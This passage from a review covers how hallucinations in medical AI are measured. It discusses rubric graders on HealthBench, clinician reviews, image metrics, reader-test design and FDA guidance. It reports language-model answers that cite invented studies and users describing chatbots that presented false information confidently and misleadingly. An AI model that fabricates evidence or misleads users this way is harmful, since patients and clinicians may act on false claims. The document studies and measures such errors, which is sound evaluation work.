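Using a stronger grader improves error detection, but not enough. Three graders scored a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by a different model. Paired AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ties were the most common result for all three. Whether an error went unnoticed depended partly on the grader, as it does with human readers. All three graders gave the same result for only 37.7% of the pairs. They differed most over unsupported additional diagnoses, where GPT-4.1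 was at chance (0.512) and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.780.

How well rubrics detect an error also depends on the answer that contains it. Paired AUROC was 0.664 for errors planted in the answers of OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model from 2024, and 0.608 for those planted in o3's. The o3 answers were more than twice as long, and rubrics detected errors in long answers less often, but length explained less than half of the difference. If this pattern holds for newer models, rubrics may become less sensitive to single errors as answers improve.

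### What clinicians thought of the same errors

A tie would matter little if the planted errors were trivial, so twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 HealthBench pairs, nine for each type of error. Two reviewers saw each pair with the altered passage highlighted and judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the reviewers agreed with each other on 69.2% of the pairs.

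The reviewers' agreement is barely above chance. Two people who each said yes at random 80.3% of the time would agree on about 68.4% of pairs, so the reviewers' kappa is only about 0.03. Farrow and colleagues prefer to report the raw agreement because kappa is unstable when most answers are the same. That is a fair reason not to rely on the exact value, but the reviewers clearly did not share a single view of what affects care.

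Most of the disagreement concerned four types: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses, and over-triage (sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily). Reviewers agreed on only 36.1% of these pairs, compared with 84.0% for the other nine types. In one case, the altered answer supported a correct statistic about hair transplants with an invented registry study of more than 15,000 patients. A physiotherapist and a doctor agreed that the study did not exist. The physiotherapist said that inventing it was unethical but would not change the patient's management. The doctor said that it could, because the patient might be more likely to consent to the operation.

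The table compares the reviewers' judgements with the HealthBench scores. A threshold error is a recommendation of the right action with the wrong cut-off, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. The thirteenth type, failing to ask for necessary information, is missing from the table because the HealthBench test had only six such pairs.

| Planted error | Reviews that found a change to care | Reviewers agreed | No relevant criterion in the rubric | Ties | Paired AUROC |
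|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 100% | 24% | 23.6% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94.4% | 88.9% | 45% | 34.0% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94.4% | 88.9% | 47% | 38.7% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 72.2% | 44.4% | 47% | 41.8% | 0.675 |
| Omission | 94.4% | 88.9% | 35% | 55.8% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 77.8% | 77.8% | 41% | 56.0% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 66.7% | 55.6% | 64% | 69.7% | 0.552 |
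| Wrong dose | 100% | 100% | 72% | 68.5% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 66.7% | 33.3% | 79% | 72.6% | 0.541 |
| Additional diagnosis | 72.2% | 44.4% | 80% | 66.8% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 100% | 88% | 71.9% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50.0% | 22.2% | 95% | 65.6% | 0.516 |

The four types that divided the reviewers account for 654 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, about a third, and fabricated evidence alone accounts for 436. Some of the ties are therefore defensible, since clinicians disagreed about whether those errors affected care.

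Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold said that it could change the patient's care, yet about 70% of these pairs tied, and the paired AUROC was not clearly above chance for either type. The reviewers saw only nine pairs of each type, so their unanimity is not a precise estimate. But this result would be very unlikely if most dose errors were harmless, and detection was also poor on the other two benchmarks.

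### Criteria that nobody thought to write

Farrow and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to coverage. Three language models labelled whether each question-specific criterion referred to the content that an error had changed, and by majority vote only 8.1% of the criteria did. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that an answer might wrongly advise waiting, and will include a criterion about emergency care, but is unlikely to list every dose and cut-off that an answer might mention.

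Adding criteria does not solve this by itself. HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties but no higher paired AUROC, because irrelevant criteria broke ties in both directions. Relevant criteria helped, but less than one might expect, with a paired AUROC of 0.616 for those about the altered dose and 0.638 for those about the altered threshold. Gaps in coverage therefore can't fully explain the low AUROC. The grader may have applied some criteria wrongly, and a criterion can mention a drug's dose without giving the correct number.

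The researchers also added a criterion for each type of error, such as whether the answer cites a fictional study. The grader then detected 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions.

Even the 90.6% is misleading. When Farrow and colleagues replaced 30 invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the grader labeled 29 of them fabricated, and its stated reason was sometimes that 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The criterion mostly detected that an answer cited a study, whether or not the study existed. It was triggered by only 1.1% of the original answers, so without the test on real studies it would have looked excellent.

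### Looking the claims up

A retrieval-based fact check compares an answer with outside evidence, so nobody has to predict the error. In Farrow and colleagues' version, GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, turns each one into a Google search, and decides whether the results support the claim. They applied it to 380 pairs of HealthBench answers that the rubric had scored equally. They left out errors of omission because the method can only check claims that appear in the answer.

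The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It did best on fabricated evidence, wrong doses and additional diagnoses, which rubrics detect poorly. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers.

Nobody verified those flags, so some may be real mistakes by o3 and others may be true statements for which the search found no support. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers contained a serious error, the program would catch about 78 of them but also flag about 498 of the 900 good answers, and somebody would have to check every flagged answer. Searching a curated medical collection instead of the open web might reduce the false alarms, but Farrow and colleagues did not test this because of the cost.

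"Unsupported" also means something different here than in an entailment check. A summary that says a patient takes a common blood thinner could pass a web search even if the patient has never taken it, because the drug exists, the dose is normal, and the patient's record isn't on the web.

### Averages over a whole image

Image metrics can miss a false structure because they average a small error with a large amount of correct material, just as word overlap misses a lost "no". Structural similarity (SSIM), one of the most common image metrics, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the output and the reference, then averages the results over all windows.

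Suppose a program draws a false vessel in a 20 by 20 pixel patch of a 256 by 256 pixel image. The patch covers 0.6% of the image. If similarity is 0.95 everywhere else and 0.30 in the patch, the average is 0.946. A second image has no false vessel but is slightly blurred, with a similarity of 0.93 everywhere. A metric that averages similarity ranks the blurred image lower, although the blurred image would be safer for a doctor to use.

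SSIM, which researchers still use, could miss hallucinations in this way in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete data. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries were all networks trained end to end, meaning they learned to turn measurements into finished images by minimising the difference from complete scans. If that difference, like SSIM, is averaged over the image, training also hardly penalises a small false vessel.

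*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such metrics fail. The researchers needed images in which they knew where the hallucinations were. Two experts marked 50 images by hand, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.30), so the researchers made the hallucinations themselves.

HalluGen uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps. Normally each step also pulls the image towards the scanner's measurements. In one to three chosen patches, HalluGen instead pushes the image away from either the measurements or the true image, while the model keeps the result looking like a brain. Two experts tried to tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions and were right 50.5% of the time, so the false structures were plausible to at least these two observers.

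The data set has three versions of each of 1,450 simulated low-field brain scans: one without planted hallucinations, one with hallucinations that contradict the measurements, and one with hallucinations that fit them. The table gives the probability that a metric scores a random image with a hallucination worse than a random image without one. The last column covers 300 hand-labelled outputs of real restoration networks from 2017 to 2021.

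| Metric | Contradicts the measurements | Fits the measurements | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| PSNR, based on average pixel error | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LPIPS, based on a network's image features | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

SSIM did no better than chance on the first kind of hallucination and worse than chance on the second, where it tended to give the altered images better scores. SHAFE, the metric that Kim and colleagues propose, performed much better because it does not weight all patches equally. It uses a pretrained network to describe each patch, measures the difference δ between the output and the reference, and gives patch *i* the weight

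wᵢ = exp(δᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(δⱼ/τ)

Here τ controls how strongly the worst patches dominate the score, and is not a plausibility threshold. Suppose an image has 99 patches with a difference of 0.1 and one false patch with a difference of 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.108, close to the 0.1 it would be without the false patch. With τ at 0.1, the false patch receives about 97% of the weight and the score is 0.87.

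SHAFE's gain on real images depends on the network used to describe the patches. With ResNet50, SHAFE did no better than average pixel error. SHAFE's weights also depend only on the size of a difference, so a large but harmless distortion at the edge of the brain would dominate the score just as a false lesion would. The metric still needs the complete reference image, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a fast scan.

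Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that needs only the restored image and the measurements. On their own test images, it scored 0.91 for hallucinations that contradict the measurements and 0.77 for those that fit them. On the real outputs, it scored 0.73. The lower score for hallucinations that fit the measurements is unsurprising, because there is no conflict to detect, as in the two-pixel thyroid.

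### Distances without a natural cut-off

Tivnan and colleagues proposed the hallucination index in 2024 to compare whole sets of images. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) describes the index as the Hellinger distance between the distribution of reconstructed images and a reference distribution that counts as free of hallucinations. The reference comes from the forward diffusion process, which adds noise to images step by step. The calculation treats both distributions as approximately normal.

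The Hellinger distance is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that are *d* apart, it is

H = √(1 − exp(−d²/8σ²))

The index is 0.34 for a shift of one standard deviation, 0.63 for a shift of two, and 0.93 for a shift of four. No value on this scale marks where hallucination begins. A uniform change in brightness and an invented structure could both produce 0.34, although Xia and colleagues would call only the invented structure a hallucination. The index can rank reconstruction methods, but because it is a single number, it does not show where in an image the problem lies.

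CHEM tries to find the location and to derive the cut-off from data. It first breaks an image into wavelets or shearlets, which are components that describe edges and textures of different sizes and directions. It then uses a set of calibration images, for which the truth is known, to estimate how far the model usually misses on each component. This gives an interval around each prediction that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, 99% in the galaxy experiments. Only the part of an error that extends beyond the interval counts:

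score = min{max(|prediction − truth| − radius, 0), θ}

The cap θ prevents one extreme component from dominating the average. If the prediction is 5.0 and the truth is 4.2, the score is 0.3 with a radius of 0.5 and zero with a radius of 1.

Calibration adjusts the intervals to each model, so the truth should fall outside them about 1% of the time whether the model is good or bad. CHEM therefore compares how far errors go beyond the intervals, not how many do. A model that often invents the same texture will have wide intervals for it, so CHEM may not count the invention as an error. Farquhar and colleagues' test for confabulation has a similar limit.

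Li and colleagues tested CHEM on images of galaxies and on ordinary photographs. In the galaxy experiments, a U-Net trained to minimise squared error produced false textures, and CHEM highlighted them. Two other networks produced no noticeable hallucinations in the examples shown. Medical scans would be a harder test, because the interval guarantee requires the calibration images and the new images to come from the same population. If a hospital calibrated the method on adults and then scanned children, the 99% guarantee might no longer hold, and the hospital could not detect this from the score without complete scans of the children.

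## How should an evaluation be designed when judges differ?

When patients, doctors and programs judge the same output differently, an evaluator should find the errors first and then test separately who accepts them. Suppose a hospital wants a program to write discharge summaries. General practitioners (GPs) will use the summaries to continue treatment, and patients will use them to take the right tablets at home. The hospital could proceed in this order:

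1. Name the users, the tasks and the reference. GPs and patients have different tasks here, so each group needs its own reader test. The reference could be the hospital record plus the pharmacy's list of dispensed drugs, with a rule for which takes precedence when they conflict.
2. Fix the unit to count before anyone reads an output. Reiter, citing Thomson and colleagues, points out in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that the number of hallucinations in a text can depend on how one analyses it. If a patient has never had a stroke or taken warfarin, "He has taken warfarin since his stroke in 2019" is one false sentence but two or three false claims. Either unit will do if the hospital uses it for every program.
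3. Find the errors with the reference in hand. Two checkers compare each summary with the reference and list every difference, including omissions and errors that look absurd. They can't take part in the next step, because they already know the answers.
4. Show the summaries to the intended users without the reference, and give them about as much time as they would have at work. For each statement, they say whether they would act on it, check it or reject it. This works better than asking whether it is a hallucination, since readers who agree that a statement is false may still disagree about the word. For an omission, the hospital records whether they ask for the missing information.
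5. Rate severity separately. Other clinicians grade the harm each error would do if somebody believed it and acted on it, using one of the existing severity scales. A tenfold overdose is severe even if every pharmacist would notice it. If the raters also take into account how easy an error is to notice, plausibility counts twice.
6. Report the results for each kind of user and task before combining them. Anyone who then wants a single figure has to state the weights, and readers with other priorities can change them.

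The hospital can choose a program without a plausibility threshold. If it needs to label some errors as hallucinations, it can apply a threshold to the acceptance rates from step 4.

### Why readers must also see correct statements

A reader who rejects every statement catches every error, so readers need to see correct statements too, preferably matched to the false ones. For example, half of the GPs see a sentence with the correct dose of a drug, and the other half see the same sentence with the wrong dose.

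Suppose a GP and a junior doctor each catch 60% of the errors, so both have an acceptance rate of 0.40. But the GP also flags 10% of the correct statements, and the junior doctor flags 40% of them. In 1,000 statements with 50 errors, each would catch 30 errors, but the GP would flag 95 correct statements and the junior doctor 380.

Psychologists summarise such results with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

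d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors that a reader flags, and F, the false alarm rate, is the share of correct statements the reader flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A reader who flags errors and correct statements equally often has a d′ of 0. Since z(0.60) is 0.253, z(0.10) is −1.282 and z(0.40) is −0.253, d′ is about 1.54 for the GP and 0.51 for the junior doctor.

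In the model behind the formula, each statement arouses some suspicion, and the reader flags it if the suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off. Errors arouse more suspicion on average than correct statements, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. A reader can therefore catch more errors either by distinguishing them better from correct statements, which raises d′, or by lowering the cut-off, which leaves d′ unchanged. If the junior doctor raised the cut-off enough to flag only 10% of correct statements, the share of errors caught would fall from 60% to about 22%.

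This calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve for both kinds of statement, that the two curves are equally wide, and that the reader's cut-off stays the same throughout the test. Equal width is doubtful for clinical text. If some errors are obvious and others are invisible, the curve for errors is wider, and the same reader will have a different d′ at different cut-offs. The hospital should therefore publish H and F alongside d′. It could also ask readers how sure they are of each answer, to show how their performance changes with the cut-off.

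One test also gives only an imprecise estimate of one reader's ability. If the GP judged 20 errors and 20 correct statements, the 95% confidence interval for a d′ of 1.54 would run from roughly 0.6 to 2.5.

The share of errors in the test also affects the result, because readers who notice that half of the statements are wrong will probably become more suspicious than they are at work. Suppose the GP flags only 2% of correct statements on an ordinary day. With the same d′, the GP would catch about 30% of errors instead of 60%, so the acceptance rate would be 0.70 instead of 0.40. An even mix is efficient for comparing readers, but it can make a program look safer than it is. A realistic mix avoids this, but if one statement in 100 is wrong, each reader has to judge 1,000 statements to see ten errors.

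### Choosing between two programs

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two programs and tests each on 200 cases. System A makes 40 errors, 4 of them major. System B makes 25 errors, 10 of them major. In the reader tests, GPs accept 75% of A's major errors and 20% of B's, while patients accept all the major errors from both systems.

| Measure | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 40 | 25 | B |
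| Major errors | 4 | 10 | A |
| Weighted total, one major error = 2 minor | 44 | 35 | B |
| Weighted total, one major error = 5 minor | 56 | 65 | A |
| Major errors left after GPs' review | 3 | 2 | B |
| Major errors that patients accept | 4 | 10 | A |

B wins by simple count. If a major error weighs as much as *w* minor ones, A's total is 36 + 4*w* and B's is 15 + 10*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 3.5, and A wins at any higher weight. This break-even weight is more useful to publish than a weighted total, because people who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above 3.5. If a minor error takes up two minutes of a GP's time and a major one puts a patient in hospital, A wins whether the weight is 50 or 500.

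Review by GPs reverses the programs' ranking on major errors. This could happen if A's major errors were wrong doses within the normal range, which look ordinary, and B's were combinations of drugs that no doctor would prescribe. The hospital should then prefer B if GPs correct every summary before patients see it, and A if the summaries go straight to patients. It might even use both programs, and averaging the two reader tests would hide the reason to do so.

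The numbers are too small for much confidence in either choice. If GPs let through 30% of B's major errors instead of 20%, three would remain from each system. If both systems were equally likely to make major errors, 14 errors would still split at least as unevenly as 4 and 10 about 18% of the time. With twice as many cases and the same proportions (8 and 20), that would fall to about 4%. These figures assume that errors are independent. If several came from one badly organised patient record, the hospital would need even more cases.

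### Majority, expert or share of votes

The checkers in step 3 will sometimes disagree about whether a statement is an error. The simplest solution is a majority vote, which produces one label but treats a statement that three of five checkers flag the same as one that all five flag. Another is to have an expert decide, as several of the medical studies did. This works well when the expert can look up the answer, such as the maximum dose of a drug. Otherwise, the expert's decision is just another opinion, and the final label doesn't show that the checkers disagreed.

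An evaluator can also keep the share of votes and treat it as a probability. SHROOM, a 2024 competition for programs that detect hallucinations in model-written translations, paraphrases and word definitions, used both yes-or-no labels and probabilities. According to *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024), which describes one team's entry, the organisers scored each program on how often it matched the official label and how closely its probabilities ranked the outputs in the same order as the official ones.

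The 2025 competition, Mu-SHROOM, asked where in an answer the hallucination was. It covered answers from language models in 14 languages. As *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains, a passage received a "soft" label if at least one annotator had marked it and a "hard" label if more than half had. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gives the two scores. One is the correlation between a program's probabilities and the annotators'. The other measures overlap with the hard label:

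overlap = characters that both marked ÷ characters that either marked

Suppose the record gives a dose of 25 mg and the output gives "50 mg". All five annotators mark "50", and two of them also mark the unit. The hard label covers only the two characters of "50". A program that marks all five characters of "50 mg", including the space, gets an overlap of 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, even though it found the error. Under the soft label, the unit has a probability of 0.4 instead of zero, so marking it is a smaller mistake.

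Vote shares keep more information than a majority label, but a share based on five votes is imprecise. If three of five annotators flag a statement, the 95% confidence interval for the share in a larger group runs from about 0.23 to 0.88. Vote shares also measure different things in different steps. The share among checkers who have the reference measures how debatable the label is, while the share among users who don't have it measures how many of them would notice something wrong. The users' share equals one minus the acceptance rate if flagging is the only way to reject a statement.

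Pooling votes from different kinds of judges can make the vote share meaningless. In this invented example, five pharmacists and five patients who have had the treatment judge three statements.

| Statement | Pharmacists who flag it | Patients who flag it | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 |
| "The injection is painless" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.5 |
| "Recovery is usually quick" | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.5 |

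All three statements have the same share of votes, but only the last one is hard to judge. The pharmacists all agree about the dose, and the patients all agree about the pain. The hospital should therefore store each vote with the voter's role, which takes almost no effort and lets it use any of the other methods later.

Neither competition graded severity. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), by a team from Central China Normal University, calls for an annotation scheme that accounts for severity and handles disagreement better. The team's program prompted several language models in different roles to imitate a group of annotators. This costs less than hiring annotators, but the spread of votes may reflect the prompts more than differences in what real readers know.

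### When is a disagreement worth keeping?

Disagreement is noise if it would disappear or change at random when the same people judged the same statement again. It can arise when someone skips a line, presses the wrong key or gets tired. The hospital can estimate how common noise is by having the same readers judge some of the statements again a few weeks later, in a different order. If a GP contradicts her own earlier answers on 10% of them, a similar rate of disagreement between two GPs needs no further explanation. Averaging over more readers reduces the effect of noise.

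Disagreement caused by a difference in knowledge persists when people judge again, and adding readers makes it clearer. If 80% of pharmacists and 10% of patients reject a wrong dose, testing ten times as many of each will not make the percentages converge. Showing both groups the relevant passage in the reference after they have answered can identify such a difference. If the patients then reject the dose too, they had lacked the information. The evaluation should still report the original answers, since patients at home won't have that passage.

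People can also know the same facts and understand the words differently. Reiter describes a basketball report in which the "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Some readers took the word to mean three players and others two, so some thought the sentence false. This is a fault in the instructions or the text, and a definition would fix it. Reiter also describes a tourism text that calls an attraction 10 km away "close". A definition would help less here, because 10 km is close for someone with a car and far for someone on foot. Readers' tasks can differ in a similar way in a hospital, where a summary that describes a patient as "independent" may be true enough for a surgeon but wrong for the person arranging home care.

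The physiotherapist and the doctor disagreed about the invented hair transplant study, but they also agreed on the facts. An evaluator who treated their disagreement as noise and averaged their judgments would lose the doctor's point about consent.

Evaluators seldom know in advance which kind of disagreement they have. They can reasonably look for patterns by role, setting and type of error before treating the remaining disagreement as noise. With many small groups, some patterns will appear by chance, so the hospital should choose the important comparisons beforehand and test any others on new cases.

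### Asking users how reliable a model seemed

Reader tests are laborious, and a questionnaire is much quicker. The System Hallucination Scale (SHS) of Müller and colleagues has ten items, two for each of five qualities: factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptiveness and responsiveness to guidance. One item in each pair is favourable, such as "The response was factually reliable", and the other is unfavourable. After using a model, a person rates agreement with each item from −2 to 2. If *p* is the answer to the favourable item and *n* the answer to the unfavourable one, then

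quality score = (*p* − *n*) ÷ 4

consistency = (*p* + *n*) ÷ 4

The overall score is the average of the five quality scores and runs from −1 to 1. If a user agrees (1) that sources were easy to verify and strongly disagrees (−2) that the model omitted or invented them, the quality score is 0.75 and the consistency score is −0.25. If the user agrees with both items, the quality score is 0 and the consistency score is 0.5. Müller and colleagues treat a consistency score more than 0.25 from zero as a sign that the user may have been unsure or misunderstood an item.

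The researchers tried the scale on 193 adults in October and November 2025. Each participant used two of five free chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek) for 15 minutes each, which produced 386 completed questionnaires. The researchers specify versions for only two of the chatbots, a GPT-4-based ChatGPT and Claude 3 Sonnet, and both were already old. Participants had to ask at least three questions on subjects they knew or could check and at least three trick questions, such as questions about people who do not exist.

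The questionnaire took 4.2 minutes on average. Answers to its items were correlated strongly enough to suggest that the items measure one underlying opinion (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum). Of the 47 student experimenters who ran the sessions, 87.2% thought participants understood the items. Müller and colleagues caution that the trick questions spread the scores out, which tends to raise alpha, so alpha might be lower in ordinary use.

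The averages were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for source reliability and 0.09 for deceptiveness, where a higher score is better. Users agreed in 43.8% of the questionnaires that the model had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, but in 22.8% that it had frequently produced false information. A single accuracy rating would not have shown this difference. The deceptiveness items also had the least consistent answers, with 61.0% of pairs within the 0.25 limit, compared with 74.3% for logical coherence.

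The main weakness of SHS is that nobody has compared its scores with a count of actual errors. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the scale measures perceived reliability and does not detect hallucinations. Users can't report errors they don't recognise, so the most convincing errors may not affect the score. One of the favourable items is "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize". Someone who notices one absurd claim and misses nine believable ones could sincerely agree with it, which would improve the score of a dangerous model. Participants in the study were better placed than most users to recognise errors, since they had chosen questions they could check and written the traps themselves.

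Müller and colleagues propose a test of at least 200 conversations in which experts also check the facts. They expect a correlation of at least 0.40 between SHS and factual precision, and say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.20. Until someone runs that test, the hospital can use SHS to learn why users distrust a program, but not to decide whether the program is safe.

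They also suggest giving SHS to at least 30 representative users alongside an automated test of accuracy and looking for cases where the results diverge. High accuracy with a poor deceptiveness score might mean that errors are rare but hard to catch, and that the interface needs clearer sources or warnings. But users can't report being misled until they discover it. The hospital could have users complete the questionnaire before and after seeing the errors from step 3. A large drop in scores would suggest that they had missed many of the errors, although it might also reflect annoyance at having missed them.

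### What a program can do, and what the rest costs

Finding the errors takes most of the time in this procedure. The following estimate for systems A and B uses invented but plausible times.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries with the reference | 400 summaries, 2 checkers, 10 minutes each | 133 |
| Reader tests | 20 GPs and 20 patients, 40 statements each, 1.5 minutes per statement | 40 |
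| Rating severity | 65 errors, 3 clinicians, 2 minutes each | 6.5 |

The comparison takes about three-quarters of the 180 hours, so an automated metric could save the most time there. If a metric flags half of the summaries, and the checkers read those 200 and a random 40 of the rest, their work falls from 133 hours to 80.

They can't skip the random sample, because it is the only evidence of what the metric misses. If one of the 40 sampled summaries contains a major error, the best estimate is that five of the 200 unflagged summaries do. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 26, and the comparison between A and B could reverse within that range. A larger sample would narrow the interval but reduce the saving.

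Screening can also favour one system. Existing rubrics miss most wrong doses, so if A's major errors were wrong doses and B's were missed contraindications, a rubric would find more of B's. The hospital should first plant errors of the kinds it cares about and measure how many the screening metric finds. If the two systems make different kinds of error, paying for the full comparison may be safer.

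A metric is more clearly useful after the choice, when it can compare thousands of summaries with their records every week and alert staff when the number of flags rises. Even if it misses half of the errors, a sudden increase in flags is a reason for people to look, provided that the metric hasn't changed.

Step 4 still needs human readers, since its aim is to learn what those readers accept. A language model instructed to behave like a patient might predict their answers, but the hospital would have to test actual patients to show that the model's answers match theirs. Clinicians also need to rate severity and decide which inferences are reasonable, at least for a sample. A hospital that can't afford 40 readers could test only the major errors and their correct counterparts. It wouldn't learn whether readers accept minor errors, but that matters less.

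### What the FDA asks about users

American regulators already require some of this for medical devices. The FDA's most relevant guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft and is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began this month, and plans to draft advice on generative AI. The FDA has finalised a separate document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on how manufacturers can plan changes to AI devices.

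In its January 2025 draft, the FDA points out that AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model, whereas for a device it means objective evidence that the product consistently meets the requirements of its specific intended use. The draft quotes an existing regulation under which devices must suit defined user needs and manufacturers must test them in actual or simulated use. (An international standard is due to replace most of that regulation in February 2026, with requirements the FDA considers substantially similar.) A developer who tests a summary program only against transcripts would have trouble meeting the testing requirement, because no user takes part.

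The draft also recommends evaluating performance across subgroups. Its examples of where bias may arise include different healthcare settings, input devices, sexes and ages, none of which is a kind of reader. A developer could therefore test a program on many kinds of patient and still show the outputs only to specialists.

In August 2026, the agency went further in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the public can comment until 19 October. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency acknowledges in the paper that some users may not recognise incorrect outputs and may rely on them to their detriment.

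Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal in detail, though Innolitics, a consultancy, sells help with FDA submissions. The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from offering information to treating a patient without supervision. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Devices for patients may rank higher on the second axis because patients can't check the output. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive.

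The consequence axis is similar to severity. Neither axis measures how believable a device's errors are, so systems A and B, which do the same job, would probably be placed at the same point. The assumption about patients is reasonable for drug doses, but too pessimistic for a summary of their own history, because they may be the only people who can spot a mistake in it.

The FDA would have manufacturers test the finished product, not just the underlying model, first on benchmarks and then in more realistic conditions. Where a question has no single right answer, they might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. A consensus, like a majority vote, conceals how divided the panel was. Language models could also adjudicate if they met the same standard as human experts for independence from the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics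 welcomes this and suggests that people label 1,000 of 10,000 reports to train a model that judges the rest. That could make step 3 much cheaper, but it would not show what users accept.

The paper lists five ways to confirm performance: retrospective evaluation on real patient data, shadow deployment, tests with actors as patients, clinicians' judgement of real cases, and prospective studies. In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a hospital but its outputs are hidden from those giving care. This counts errors safely, but it can't produce an acceptance rate because the intended users never see the errors. Actors follow a script, so their reactions may not match those of worried patients. For a program that writes to patients, a prospective study would be the most direct test, but the FDA is considering requiring one only for some devices.
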